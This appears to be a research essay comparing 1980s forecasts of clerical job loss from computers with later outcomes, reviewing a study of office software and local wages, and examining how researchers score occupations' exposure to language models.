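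Leontief and Duchin forecast that the economy would need 45 percent fewer clerical workers as a whole in 2000 than it would without further automation. Their share of employment would drop from 17.8 percent in 1978 to 11.4 percent. But total employment in this scenario grew by 76 percent, so the number of clerical workers would still have risen by about 13 percent. The country would not have had enough people to fill so many jobs in total. When they reduced economic growth to fit the available workforce, the result implied at least 7 percent fewer clerical jobs than in 1978.

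David Roessner's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied only banking and insurance, but in more detail. The team listed the tasks that clerks performed, estimated how much time future machines would save on each, and surveyed industry officials about their expectations. Researchers now score exposure to language models in a similar way. Even assuming that both industries would grow by about 3 percent a year, the team forecast that clerical employment would fall by 22 percent in insurance and 10 percent in banking between 1980 and 2000.

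The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed these forecasts and did its own case studies of offices. It gave no figure, but thought office jobs would most likely grow more slowly and might fall in number before 2000. It expected offices to automate quickly because they could do so cheaply, a few tasks at a time. If every industry automated at once, a bookkeeper who lost a job in one would struggle to find similar work in another.

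### Working from past employment

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected clerical jobs to grow by 26 percent between 1982 and 1995, about as fast as all jobs. It forecast how fast each industry would grow and mostly assumed that each occupation would keep its usual share of that industry's jobs, with some adjustment for new technology.

The Office of Technology Assessment objected that this method assumed recent declines were caused by the recession and would soon reverse. For example, the number of bookkeepers who kept records by hand had just fallen by 3.9 percent, but the Bureau forecast that it would grow by 13 to 18 percent. The Bureau also forecast a 16 percent increase in typists, although their number had fallen by 23 percent in the 1970s.

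Hunt and Hunt examined the roughly 4 million clerical jobs that employers added between 1972 and 1982. About 3 million came from the growth of the whole economy, 600,000 from clerks' concentration in fast-growing industries, and at most 450,000 from industries increasing their ratio of clerks to other workers. If computers had been replacing clerks on a large scale, this last figure should have been negative. It was negative in finance, which had invested heavily in automation, but the other two effects there were more than six times as large.

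Hunt and Hunt found "no persuasive evidence" that clerical employment would decline significantly. They thought it was unlikely to grow much more slowly than total employment over the following decade.

The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion, but it had commissioned Hunt and Hunt's review, so this is not independent support. Its panel of academics, business people and union representatives also drew on other commissioned studies. In *Computer Chips and Paper Clips*, the panel gave a "most plausible worst case" in which the clerical share of employment fell by no more than 2 percentage points by 1995. The number of clerical jobs would still grow by about 0.8 percent a year, compared with 2.6 percent a year from 1972 to 1982.

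| Forecast | Period | Change in clerical jobs | Change in all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1982 to 1995 | +26% | +25% |
| National Research Council, worst case | 1982 to 1995 | +10.5% | +22.2% |
| Leontief and Duchin, rapid automation | 1978 to 2000 | about +13% | +76% |
| Leontief and Duchin, limited to available workers | 1978 to 2000 | −7% or lower | +45% at most |
| Roessner's team, banking only | 1980 to 2000 | −10% | not forecast |
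| Roessner's team, insurance only | 1980 to 2000 | −22% | not forecast |

### Timing and size

According to official figures in the Office of Technology Assessment's study, there were 16.9 million clerical workers in 1980, not counting cashiers, or 16.9 percent of all workers. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 16.5 million, or about 10 percent. The 2025 group includes many warehouse and customer service jobs, so the two counts are not exactly comparable. Still, the number seems to have changed little in 45 years, while the total workforce grew by about two-thirds.

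Clerical work's share of employment fell by about 40 percent between 1980 and 2025. Leontief and Duchin had forecast a fall of 36 percent between 1978 and 2000. They were nearly right about the size of the decline but about two decades early, since the share had fallen by only about a quarter by 2015. They also warned that more than 5 million clerical workers could be unemployed by 1990 if schools and training did not adapt, but unemployment on that scale did not occur.

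The Office of Technology Assessment was also too early in its forecast. It thought the number of office jobs might start to fall before 2000, but clerical employment kept growing with the workforce through the 1990s. The decline it described fits the years after 2000 much better.

The National Research Council and Hunt and Hunt forecast more accurately over the ten years they considered. The clerical share of employment had fallen by about 4 percentage points by 2015, so the fall by 1995 was probably within the Council panel's limit of 2 points. But the share had already peaked around 1980, which Hunt and Hunt's method could not show because it averaged the years from 1972 to 1982.

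The Bureau had the same weakness and made larger errors. It extrapolated the growth of the 1970s even for typists and bookkeepers, whose long decline had begun or was about to begin.

### Why the machine-based forecasts were too early

One reason is that forecasters overestimated how much of a job the machine could do. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processing would affect 80 percent of a secretary's time. The editor Walter Kleinschrod had cited findings that typing and proofreading took up 19 percent of a secretary's time. With that figure in their calculation, word processing would save 11 percent of secretarial labor instead of 45 percent.

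Secretarial jobs eventually disappeared in large numbers, mostly because managers began to type their own letters. An estimate of how much faster a secretary could type would not have predicted that. The Office of Technology Assessment came closer to the mechanism when it forecast that much data entry would disappear, either because customers would do it themselves, as they already did at cash machines, or because one company's computer would send records directly to another's.

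Forecasters also disagreed about demand. Hunt and Hunt criticized Leontief and Duchin, and Roessner's team, for assuming a revolution in how offices worked while leaving the demand for their services unchanged. Cheaper office work should lower prices and lead companies to offer new services. Many products also needed more information than before, which meant more clerical work for each one sold. By contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment thought Leontief and Duchin had overestimated demand by assuming strong growth and ignoring imports.

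Hunt and Hunt's argument held up better for about the first 15 years, and the Office of Technology Assessment's own study contains evidence for it. American life insurers' sales rose by more than 49 percent in the 1970s, while their workforce grew by less than 10 percent. Bell Canada's output rose by more than 500 percent between 1952 and 1972, while its use of labor grew by less than 15 percent. In both cases, demand grew fast enough to outweigh a very large saving of labor.

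Demand also kept up the number of bank tellers past 2000, the year by which Roessner's team had expected banks to employ fewer clerks. This ended once customers moved to online banking, so Hunt and Hunt's argument held for tellers only for a time.

Slow reorganization also delayed the losses. The Office of Technology Assessment found that few companies could show that automation had reduced their staff, and that many had hired more people. Offices had bought computers without changing how they divided the work. The agency considered this a transitional problem and expected productivity gains to appear within a few years. But managers resisted typing for most of the 1980s, and Cabot Bank began to photograph checks only in 1994.

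### Which workers the forecasts named

The forecasters were more accurate about which clerical jobs would disappear than about when. The Office of Technology Assessment expected data entry and other narrow, repetitive jobs to disappear first. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast 11 percent fewer data entry operators by 1995. Typing jobs, which consisted mostly of keyboard work, later almost vanished.

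The forecasts were much less accurate about managers. Leontief and Duchin forecast 41 percent fewer managers in 2000 than without automation, nearly as large a reduction as for clerks. They expected managers' share of employment to fall from 9.5 to 7.2 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment also expected companies to need fewer junior managers, since computers could collect and format the information they passed upward. This was a reasonable inference, since Osterman found that computers had reduced managers' jobs in the 1970s. But management and other well-paid jobs later made up a growing share of employment. Leontief and Duchin were right that professionals would gain.

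Forecasts about particular groups are harder to check. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that Black and Hispanic women held a disproportionate share of the jobs that computers would affect directly, and that clerical work had often been the first white-collar job open to disadvantaged groups. The National Research Council's panel shared this concern about minority women, noting that they worked in relatively few clerical occupations and had often received worse schooling. It thought disabled women might also be hit harder. Women in general had received less training from their employers, which would make it harder for them to move to other work.

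Employment totals cannot confirm these warnings. Kogan and Papanikolaou's findings on earnings support the panel's concern about older and less educated women, but they cover many occupations and do not show whether minority women in data entry did worse than their white colleagues.

The panel's judgment about entrants was more careful and has held up better. The panel expected that some women who would once have become clerks would need other work, and thought the outcome would depend on economic growth, the women's qualifications and the enforcement of equal employment law. Women's later move into professional jobs showed that qualifications mattered a great deal. Hunt and Hunt had noted that clerical work was one of the most productive forms of training for disadvantaged workers, but their study did not cover the supply of workers, so they did not forecast what would happen to people who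 relied on clerical work for training.

The panel also argued that when most people gain from a technology and a few bear the cost, society should share that cost. It recommended retraining workers and, where employers could not keep them on, giving them enough notice to look for other work.

### What this implies for forecasts made now

Forecasts based on what language models can do use much the same reasoning as the forecasts by Leontief and Duchin and by Roessner's team. They are likely to be more reliable about which tasks will change than about when jobs will disappear, and they cannot give the net number of jobs without a separate estimate of demand. Ten years without the predicted decline would not prove such a forecast wrong, since the clerical decline forecast in the 1980s arrived about two decades late. But a handful of forecasts about one earlier technology is weak evidence that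 the delay will be the same again. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that past technology changed which workers employers wanted without permanently reducing the total, and leaves open whether AI will do the same. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* still starts from historical trends, with added research on generative AI, and on that basis its staff expect several office administration occupations to shrink. Forecasts based on trends are most likely to go wrong when an occupation that has been growing or holding steady begins to decline, as clerical work did around 1980.

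## Office software and local wages, 2007 to 2016

The forecasters of the 1980s used figures for the whole country or for whole industries, while Dillender and Forsythe compared different parts of the United States. They used online job advertisements to measure how much software employers in each area expected office support staff to use, then examined jobs and pay in the same areas. Some findings are weaker in the 2022 revision of their 2019 paper.

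The study starts in 2007, well after computers had reached most offices. The share of secretaries who used a computer at work had risen from 46 percent in 1984 to 77 percent in 1989. The study therefore covers the later spread of office software such as spreadsheets and accounting programs, not the years when managers began to type their own letters.

### Software in job advertisements

The advertisements came from Burning Glass Technologies, a company that collects them from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. About 15.5 million of those posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016 were for office support jobs. Dillender and Forsythe compared the wording with O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations, and counted the types of software each ad mentioned. The average ad for a secretary mentioned 0.9 types in 2007 and 1.7 in 2016. The average rose from 0.7 to 1.6 for bookkeeping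 clerks and stayed at about 0.2 for stock clerks.

Employers that use a lot of software may simply be choosier about whom they hire. To allow for this, another analysis used 5.3 million ads for jobs that the same employer had advertised more than once, with the same title and in the same area. This allowed comparisons of, for example, one company's ads for an executive assistant in Seattle at different times.

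An employer who writes a longer ad tends to mention more of everything, including software, qualifications and duties. The 2019 version did not allow for this. In 2022 they controlled for the number of other skills in each ad, and several effects shrank or changed direction:

| Effect of one more type of software in an ad for the same job | 2019 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ad includes an education requirement | +6.8 points | +2.8 points |
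| Chance that it requires a college degree, if it includes an education requirement | +0.3 points | +0.2 points |
| Experience required | +0.21 years | +0.12 years |
| Accounting and finance tasks per ad | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Tasks typical of shop, restaurant and care work per ad | +0.05 | −0.05 |

In the 2019 version, office jobs seemed to take on more tasks of every kind. In the 2022 version, employers who asked for more software skills added writing, research and accounting tasks to their ads but mentioned sales and physical tasks less often. They did not stop listing typing or filing. Online ads have no space limit, though, so an employer can keep listing typing even when it takes up very little of the day.

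In *Paper*, a University of Illinois News Bureau press release about the study, Forsythe says that, as a result, one or two people do the work that once occupied an office full of secretaries. These workers also use spreadsheets and take on some personnel, management or accounting work.

Cleveland Fed (2025) cites Dillender and Forsythe's study as showing that employers adopt software and then ask for more skill. The timing partly supports this. Among employers whose early ads had mentioned no software, education requirements rose sharply in the year they first asked for it and stayed higher for at least two years. But these employers had already been asking for more education than other employers. Dillender and Forsythe accept that causation could run the other way, because a better-educated workforce makes it easier to adopt software and to give office staff harder work.

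### Why local software use is not enough

Job ads in this dataset do not include pay, so Dillender and Forsythe turned to the American Community Survey for jobs and wages. They divided the country into 741 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. For each zone and year they calculated:

software use = sum over office occupations of (share of local office support jobs × software types per local ad)

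For example, if half of an area's office support workers are secretaries, whose job ads mention an average of 1.6 types of software, and half are tellers, whose job ads mention 0.2, the area scores 0.9.

Comparing this score directly with local employment would be misleading, because employers' decisions about software depend on local conditions. If a town's largest factory closes, for example, other firms may stop hiring clerks and put off buying software. The town then loses clerical jobs while using little software, which makes software look harmless. A town with many graduates may adopt software more easily and have rising pay for other reasons.

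They needed a source of differences in software use that had nothing to do with current local conditions. Microsoft Office costs the same everywhere, and how useful it is depends mostly on the job. They therefore predicted each area's software use from national trends and the industries it already had in 2000:

predicted software use = sum over office occupations of (share expected from the area's industries in 2000 × software types per ad in the rest of the country)

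An area with many law firms in 2000 would be expected to have many legal secretaries. If employers elsewhere began asking secretaries to use more software, the area's predicted software use would rise, regardless of local business conditions.

For each one-unit rise in predicted software use, actual use rose by 0.247 units and the office support share of local employment fell by 0.263 percentage points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of software, a fall of 1.06 points per unit of actual use. Comparing actual use with the employment share directly, without the prediction, gives a fall of only 0.07 points.

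### What could go wrong with the prediction

The method assumes that an area's industries in 2000 affected its later employment only through office software. This is doubtful, because areas with many law firms, accountants and consultants tend to be large cities. Dillender and Forsythe found that areas with higher predicted software use started out larger and grew faster. Legal services influenced the prediction more than any other industry, especially in a second version that used the industries of 1970.

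They tested the results in several ways:

- Leaving out areas with more than a million people: office support jobs still declined, but the gain in total employment fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.
- Using employment in bus services and urban transit in 1970, which was unrelated to later population growth: most of the results held. But it is hard to see why bus services would predict office software, except that both are common in dense cities.
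- Comparing longer periods, 2007 to 2012 and 2012 to 2016, instead of single years: the loss of office support jobs shrank to between a sixth and two-fifths of the main estimate and was not statistically significant.

Dillender and Forsythe describe the last set of results as similar but less precise. That is true of total employment, but the estimated loss of office support jobs is much smaller. The 2019 version also tried leaving out the largest tenth of areas, and the prediction then stopped working. The study is still the closest available evidence on office software and local pay, but the exact sizes of the effects it estimates are uncertain.

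### Office support workers

The main estimates are for a one-standard-deviation increase in software use, where the standard deviation measures how much areas differed in 2007. Averaged over the study years, software use was about one standard deviation above its 2007 level, so an increase of this size was typical for the period.

An increase of this size reduced the office support share of local employment by about 1 percentage point, or roughly 7 percent of office support jobs. It also raised the share of office support workers with a college degree by 2.5 to 2.8 points, from an average of about 15 percent.

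Pay rose by 3.5 to 3.8 percent for college graduates in office support jobs. NBER's summary attributes the increase to college-educated women, but the estimate covers both sexes. Workers without a degree held about 85 percent of office support jobs. Their pay fell by an estimated 1.8 percent, though this was not clearly different from zero.

The graduates' pay rise is less certain than it looks in the 2022 version. In 2019, Dillender and Forsythe allowed for areas in the same state having similar ups and downs, and one of their two estimates was only marginally significant. In 2022 they dropped this allowance, and both estimates passed the usual test for statistical significance, although their sizes had not changed.

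Employers' stated requirements explain little of the increase in graduates. Within the same job, one more type of software raised the chance of a degree requirement by only 0.2 percentage points. Employers may have created different jobs or hired graduates without asking for a degree, or more graduates may have been living in the area. When Dillender and Forsythe controlled for the share of graduates in the local population, the increase among office support workers fell from 2.8 points to about 1. They prefer the larger figure because people may have gone to college in response to changes in office jobs.

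### Everyone else in the area

Total employment rose by about 1 percentage point of the working-age population, even though office support jobs declined. Women with college degrees accounted for nearly all of the gain:

| Effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in software use | Share in work | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | +2.3 points | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Women without a degree | +0.1 points (not significant) | −4.8% |
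| Men with a degree | −0.1 points (not significant) | −2.3% |
| Men without a degree | −0.1 points (not significant) | −3.0% |

These figures include office support workers. Among people in other occupations, pay fell by about 4 percent for those without a degree. Graduates' pay fell by 2.3 percent in the main estimate. When the prediction used the industries of 1970, the fall was about 1 percent and not statistically significant.

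Dillender and Forsythe give two reasons why software for clerks might lower other people's pay. The first is competition for jobs. Women who would once have become clerks look for similar work, and employers can fill vacancies without raising wages. In food preparation and serving, pay fell by about 8 percent while the number of jobs increased. Restaurants had also hired many of the young women who could no longer become telephone operators after dial telephones arrived.

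The second explanation is competition over tasks. If a well-qualified office assistant can prepare contracts or budgets, the employer needs less of a specialist's time. Graduates' pay fell by nearly 10 percent in legal jobs and nearly 5 percent in business jobs. But the number of jobs in business occupations increased, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

The lost office support jobs amounted to about 1 percent of local employment, which seems too few to lower the pay of all other workers without degrees by 4 percent. Some of the fall in pay may have had another cause that the prediction did not remove.

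The estimated effect on the average worker also depends on the method. In the abstract of the 2019 version, Dillender and Forsythe reported that total wages per working-age person rose. They left this result out of the 2022 abstract and described the gain in the introduction as indistinguishable from zero. When they controlled for changes in each area's industries, education and immigration, average pay fell by 2.8 percent.

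### Did the software help clerks or replace them?

Dillender and Forsythe found that office support workers' pay rose by 5.5 percent relative to that of workers without degrees in other jobs, and by 3.5 percent relative to that of graduates in other jobs. In their model, such a rise is a sign that software mainly helped office support workers, so they concluded that it had augmented these workers' labor more than it had automated it.

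Average pay for office support workers rose by only 1.2 percent, which was not statistically significant. Most of their relative gain came from falling pay in other jobs, which accounted for 4.3 points of the first gap and 2.3 points of the second. If displaced clerks caused part of that fall by competing for those jobs, then automation helped produce the relative gain that was taken as a sign of augmentation.

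### Higher pay in the job and losses for the people who held it

Average pay in a job can rise even as many of the people who relied on it lose out. Suppose an area has 100 office support workers, of whom 15 are graduates earning $40,000 and 85 are non-graduates earning $30,000. Changes of the size found in the study would leave about 93 workers, of whom 17 would be graduates earning about $41,400 and 76 would be non-graduates still earning about $30,000. Average pay would rise from $31,500 to about $32,100, but nine fewer non-graduates would have an office support job.

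Accounting clerks' pay had likewise risen as their numbers fell, partly because the remaining work required more expertise.

Nobody can tell from these data what happened to the nine, because the ads describe vacancies and the American Community Survey samples different people each year. An employer could have dismissed them, waited for them to retire, or never hired them. The graduates' 3.5 percent is not necessarily a raise for anyone either. The graduates in office jobs in 2016 may have been better qualified than those who held the jobs in 2007, and some may have moved to the area from elsewhere.

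The study also has no separate results for young and old workers, so it cannot show how the losses were divided between incumbents and entrants. The pay figures are annual, so a cut in hours looks the same as a cut in hourly wages. Employment among women without degrees hardly changed on average, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of nearly half a percentage point. Researchers would have to follow the same people from one job to the next to learn what displaced clerks lost.

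### Were the remaining office jobs safer?

In the 2019 abstract, Dillender and Forsythe argued that office support jobs had become more skilled and "hence less at risk from further automation". Forsythe repeated the point to the University of Illinois News Bureau, though she expected the number of jobs to keep shrinking for a while. Dillender and Forsythe left the claim out of the 2022 abstract, but in the paper they still predict that the office support share of employment will stabilize as the work becomes less routine.

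The share has not yet stabilized. Deming, Ong and Summers found it fell faster in the decade after 2012 than in the decade before. The prediction also assumed that computers would remain poor at the writing, research and analysis that employers were adding to office jobs, but language models can now do much of that work.

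## Forecasts of which jobs language models affect

Most forecasters of how language models will affect jobs use much the same method as Roessner's team did in the 1980s. They list the tasks in a job, judge whether a machine could speed up each one, and average the judgments into an exposure score. These scores tend to rise with pay and education because lawyers, analysts and programmers spend much of the day reading and writing. But secretaries and clerks also read and write all day, and clerical jobs score higher than professional ones on the most widely used measure.

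### How researchers score a job

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set out the scoring rules that became the standard. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They took 19,265 tasks from the O*NET database and considered whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for each one without lowering quality. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labeled every task. People labeled some of the tasks and about 2,000 broader work activities. There were four labels:

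- E0, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse. Repairing equipment is E0, and so is anything that depends heavily on meeting people face to face.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone can halve the time, as with translating a text, editing a letter or summarizing a document of moderate length.
- E2, exposure through added software: a chatbot alone is not enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would be. Searching an organization's own files is an example.
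- E3, exposure through images: the worker also needs a system that can read or create pictures. Eloundou and colleagues counted these tasks as E2 in their results.

The score for an occupation is then

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks with each label. E2 tasks count for half because someone still has to build and pay for the software. Eloundou and colleagues also gave a low estimate, which counts only E1, and a high one, which counts E2 in full. They gave a job's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones.

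The example below uses five equally weighted tasks each for a secretary and a lawyer. The labels are illustrative, but they follow the rubric's examples for scheduling, searching files, legal research and negotiation, all of which are E2.

| Secretary | Label | Value | Lawyer | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft routine letters | E1 | 1 | Draft contract clauses | E1 | 1 |
| Proofread reports | E1 | 1 | Research earlier cases | E2 | 0.5 |
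| Arrange meetings and travel | E2 | 0.5 | Negotiate settlements | E2 | 0.5 |
| Find information in the firm's files | E2 | 0.5 | Question witnesses in person | E0 | 0 |
| Receive visitors | E0 | 0 | Represent clients in court | E0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.6** | **Average** | | **0.4** |

If each of the secretary's tasks takes a fifth of her week, a chatbot alone would at least halve the time for two of them, saving at least 20 percent of her week. With all the extra software, it would save at least 40 percent. Her score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that a machine could do 60 percent of her job. If the saving were 40 percent, offices would need two-thirds more secretarial work to keep the same number of secretaries, by the same arithmetic as for bank tellers, and the score does not estimate whether they would want that much more.

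Equal weights can also mislead. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, weight each task by the share of working time it takes:

exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × task value)

If the secretary spends half her week receiving visitors and divides the rest evenly, her score falls from 0.6 to about 0.38.

The labels are uncertain. Eloundou and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 gave the same task the same label 66 percent of the time, though they agreed more closely on whole occupations. The human raters knew language models well but mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier, who handles money in person, and an online merchant, who needs only a computer.

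### A clerical peak on a scale that rises with pay

Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. In their human ratings, average exposure was 0.06 for occupations that require almost no preparation and 0.47 for those that usually require a bachelor's degree. They estimated that 19 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed. Findings like these are the main basis for forecasts that language models will mostly affect educated professionals.

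Manning and Aguirre averaged the same scores over major groups of occupations. Administrative support averaged 0.525, the highest of any group, while professional and managerial occupations averaged 0.400. Within clerical work, general office clerks scored 0.50, secretaries 0.59, medical secretaries 0.62 and legal secretaries 0.75. Because the second study reuses the first study's scores, and Sam Manning worked on both, it does not independently confirm the first.

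Professionals and managers account for most of the exposed work because there are 56.9 million of them and only 17.8 million administrative support workers. Multiplying each group's size by its average exposure score gives 22.8 million for professionals and managers and 9.3 million for administrative support. Administrative support has the higher average score, so the usual forecast is wrong about which jobs are most exposed, although it is right about where most of the exposed work is.

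The clerical peak also shows up in Eloundou and colleagues' scores by the education that an occupation typically requires:

| Education typically needed to enter the occupation | Median pay | Exposure, rated by people | Exposure, rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal credential | $31,900 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High school diploma | $45,470 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Vocational award, no degree | $48,315 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
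| Some college, no degree | $40,970 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Associate's degree | $60,360 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Bachelor's degree | $78,375 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Master's degree | $79,605 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | $82,420 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Exposure mostly rises with pay across education groups up to the bachelor's degree, then falls slightly. The clearest exception is jobs whose workers typically have some college education, such as bookkeeping. Human raters scored these jobs as much more exposed than others with similar pay, and GPT-4 scored them above every other group, including jobs for graduates. For direct exposure, the share of tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up, human raters estimated 23 percent both for these jobs and for those held by bachelor's graduates, while GPT-4 estimated 34 percent for these jobs and 17 percent for the graduate jobs.

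Exposure can rise with pay overall even if a small, lower-paid group is the most exposed. Suppose an economy has 50 manual and service workers earning $35,000 with an exposure of 0.10, 12 clerks earning $45,000 with 0.525, and 38 professionals earning $90,000 with 0.400. The clerks are the most exposed, yet the correlation between pay and exposure is about 0.7, mostly because half the workers have low pay and little exposure. Eloundou and colleagues found 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, short-order cooks and stonemasons.

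### Patents, other indexes and women's jobs

In 2020, the economist Michael Webb gave jobs separate scores for their exposure to AI, conventional software and robots by comparing the wording of patents with the wording of job tasks. If many AI patents described diagnosing disease, a job that involved diagnosis would get a high AI score. According to Manning and Aguirre, he found that better-paid occupations were disproportionately exposed to AI.

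Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with Webb's, holding pay and several other measures constant. Using GPT-4's ratings, an occupation 10 places higher on Webb's 100-place software scale had a language-model score 0.011 higher. An occupation 10 places higher on his AI scale had a score 0.008 higher, and one 10 places higher on his robot scale had a score 0.038 lower. So the jobs that language models can speed up resemble the jobs affected by ordinary software at least as closely as they resemble the jobs in the AI patents. The patents Webb used predate ChatGPT, which probably explains some of this.

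*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared six measures of occupations' exposure to AI with their salaries. The four most recent measures rose with salary, while the two from 2017 and 2018 did not. The steepest rise was in a measure that weighted verbal abilities heavily and so put lawyers and teachers near the top. The 2017 measure treated creativity, social skill and dexterity as the main barriers to automation, and language models have since weakened creativity as a barrier.

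The International Labour Organization's 2025 index groups occupations worldwide by how exposed their tasks are on average and how much exposure varies from task to task. An office job in which nearly every task is exposed ranks above one that mixes exposed tasks with others only a person can do. ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI* reports the index's finding that generative AI would affect one job in four, and would more often change those jobs than replace them. The headline is exaggerated, because the three-to-one ratio applies only to the most exposed jobs in rich countries, which make up 9.6 percent of women's employment there and 3.5 percent of men's.

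Several other studies find that women are more exposed than men, largely because of the occupations they work in:

- *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compared women's and men's exposure in 138 countries and found women more exposed in most of them. The largest exceptions were countries where many women work in farming.
- Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, used Swedish administrative records and found that women were overrepresented in the occupations that generative AI was expected to affect most. They used the jobs and wages of 2021, before ChatGPT, so workers' responses to the technology could not have influenced the result.
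- Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found the same gap between women and men in the United States. They also found that white and especially Asian workers were more exposed than other racial groups.
- Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports a study by economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France. Of the 4.5 million French employees most exposed to generative AI, nearly 63 percent were women, compared with 49.5 percent of all employees. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff topped the ranking.

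In France, about 2.8 million of the most exposed employees are women, about 600,000 more than if women held the same share of these jobs as of all jobs. The French ranking is also evidence from another country that exposure peaks in clerical work, although a ranking by exposure has the same limits as the American scores.

Estimates of how many jobs language models affect vary far more than estimates of which jobs they affect most. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, collected recent studies whose estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI range from 5 to 60 percent. The studies cover different countries. They also differ in how much of a job a machine must be able to do before the job counts as exposed, so a single percentage means little without that threshold.

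### What people use Claude for

A task that a language model could speed up may still be one for which nobody uses it. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, tried to measure the difference in a study published in March by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. They matched anonymized records of Claude's use to O*NET tasks and called the result "observed exposure". Mouchel and colleagues write the rule for one task as a product:

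task coverage = A × B × C

- A is 1 if the records contain at least 100 work-related uses for the task, and otherwise 0.
- B is 1 if the task scored at least 0.5 under Eloundou and colleagues' rules, and otherwise 0.
- C runs from 0.5, when people only use Claude to help them, to 1, when Claude does the whole task.

An occupation's observed exposure is the average of these values, weighted by the time each task takes. In the example above, suppose the records show enough use for letters (C = 0.9) and proofreading (C = 0.6) but too little for her other tasks. The secretary's observed exposure would be (0.9 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.3, half her theoretical score.

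Massenkoff and McCrory calculated that a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work in computing and mathematical jobs and 90 percent in office and administrative jobs. In actual use, Claude covered only 33 percent of the work in computing and mathematical jobs. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage.

Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives came second, and data entry keyers were also in the top ten, at 67 percent. American statisticians class customer service representatives and data entry keyers as office and administrative support. The ranking based on use therefore resembles the theoretical one, with both well-paid technical workers and modestly paid clerks near the top.

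The measure has weaknesses of its own. It counts only use of Claude, so it misses a lawyer's use of a specialized legal service. B depends on labels from 2023, so even heavy use cannot raise the score of a task that Eloundou and colleagues labeled E0. Seo and Chung report in *When AI Met Gender* that women use generative AI less than men, partly because they rate their own competence lower and see more risk in the technology. Records of use could therefore understate what language models can do in jobs held mostly by women, such as secretarial work.

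### Who the most exposed workers are

Massenkoff and McCrory used a national household survey from August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none. The most exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average and tended to be older. They were 16 percentage points more likely to be women, 11 points more likely to be white, and nearly twice as likely to be Asian. About 17 percent had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed.

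The most exposed workers earn 47 percent more on average than unexposed workers such as cooks, dishwashers and bartenders, which does not show that they earn much more than the typical worker. The average also combines very different jobs. If the unexposed earned $40,000 on average, the exposed would earn $58,800, but half of them could be analysts and programmers on $75,600 and the other half clerks on $42,000, only $2,000 more than the unexposed. The finding is therefore consistent with both a threat to well-paid professionals and a threat to clerks.

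Observed exposure has a slight link to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment forecasts for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of additional observed exposure, the Bureau's growth forecast was 0.6 percentage points lower. The theoretical score alone showed no such link. The Bureau starts from past trends, so it had reason to forecast a decline in data entry long before Claude. Its forecasts for tellers and bookkeeping clerks have also been too optimistic.

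### Unemployment and the hiring of young workers

Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment in the two groups and found that any change in the gap since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was too small to distinguish from zero. They estimated that their method could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point among the most exposed workers relative to the other group. If unemployment among the most exposed had doubled, as national unemployment did in the recession of 2007 to 2009, it would have risen from 3 to 6 percent, and they would have detected it.

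This is good evidence against large-scale dismissals in exposed occupations up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence against other losses. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so it assigns no occupation to a graduate who has never had a job. A company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave also doesn't make any of its staff unemployed. Most of the offices that Weinberg studied in the 1950s would have shown no large-scale dismissals either, even though they cut a quarter of the jobs in the units they computerized.

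Massenkoff and McCrory measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month in the most exposed occupations and in those with no exposure. The share stayed at about 2 percent in the unexposed occupations but fell by about half a percentage point in the exposed ones, and the gap opened in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, relative to the unexposed occupations. There was no similar drop for workers over 25.

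The 14 percent figure is barely statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in an existing job, found other work or gone back to school. Employers may also have had other reasons to hire fewer young programmers and analysts after 2022. But a fall in hiring only among the young is what one would expect if companies were adjusting by attrition, as they did with computers in the 1950s.

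### A rubric written for GPT-4

The labels behind most of these results are more than three years old. The 2023 rubric described a model that could handle about 2,000 words at a time, had no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them, and could not see images on its own. Mouchel and colleagues note that researchers were still using these labels to study employment in 2026.

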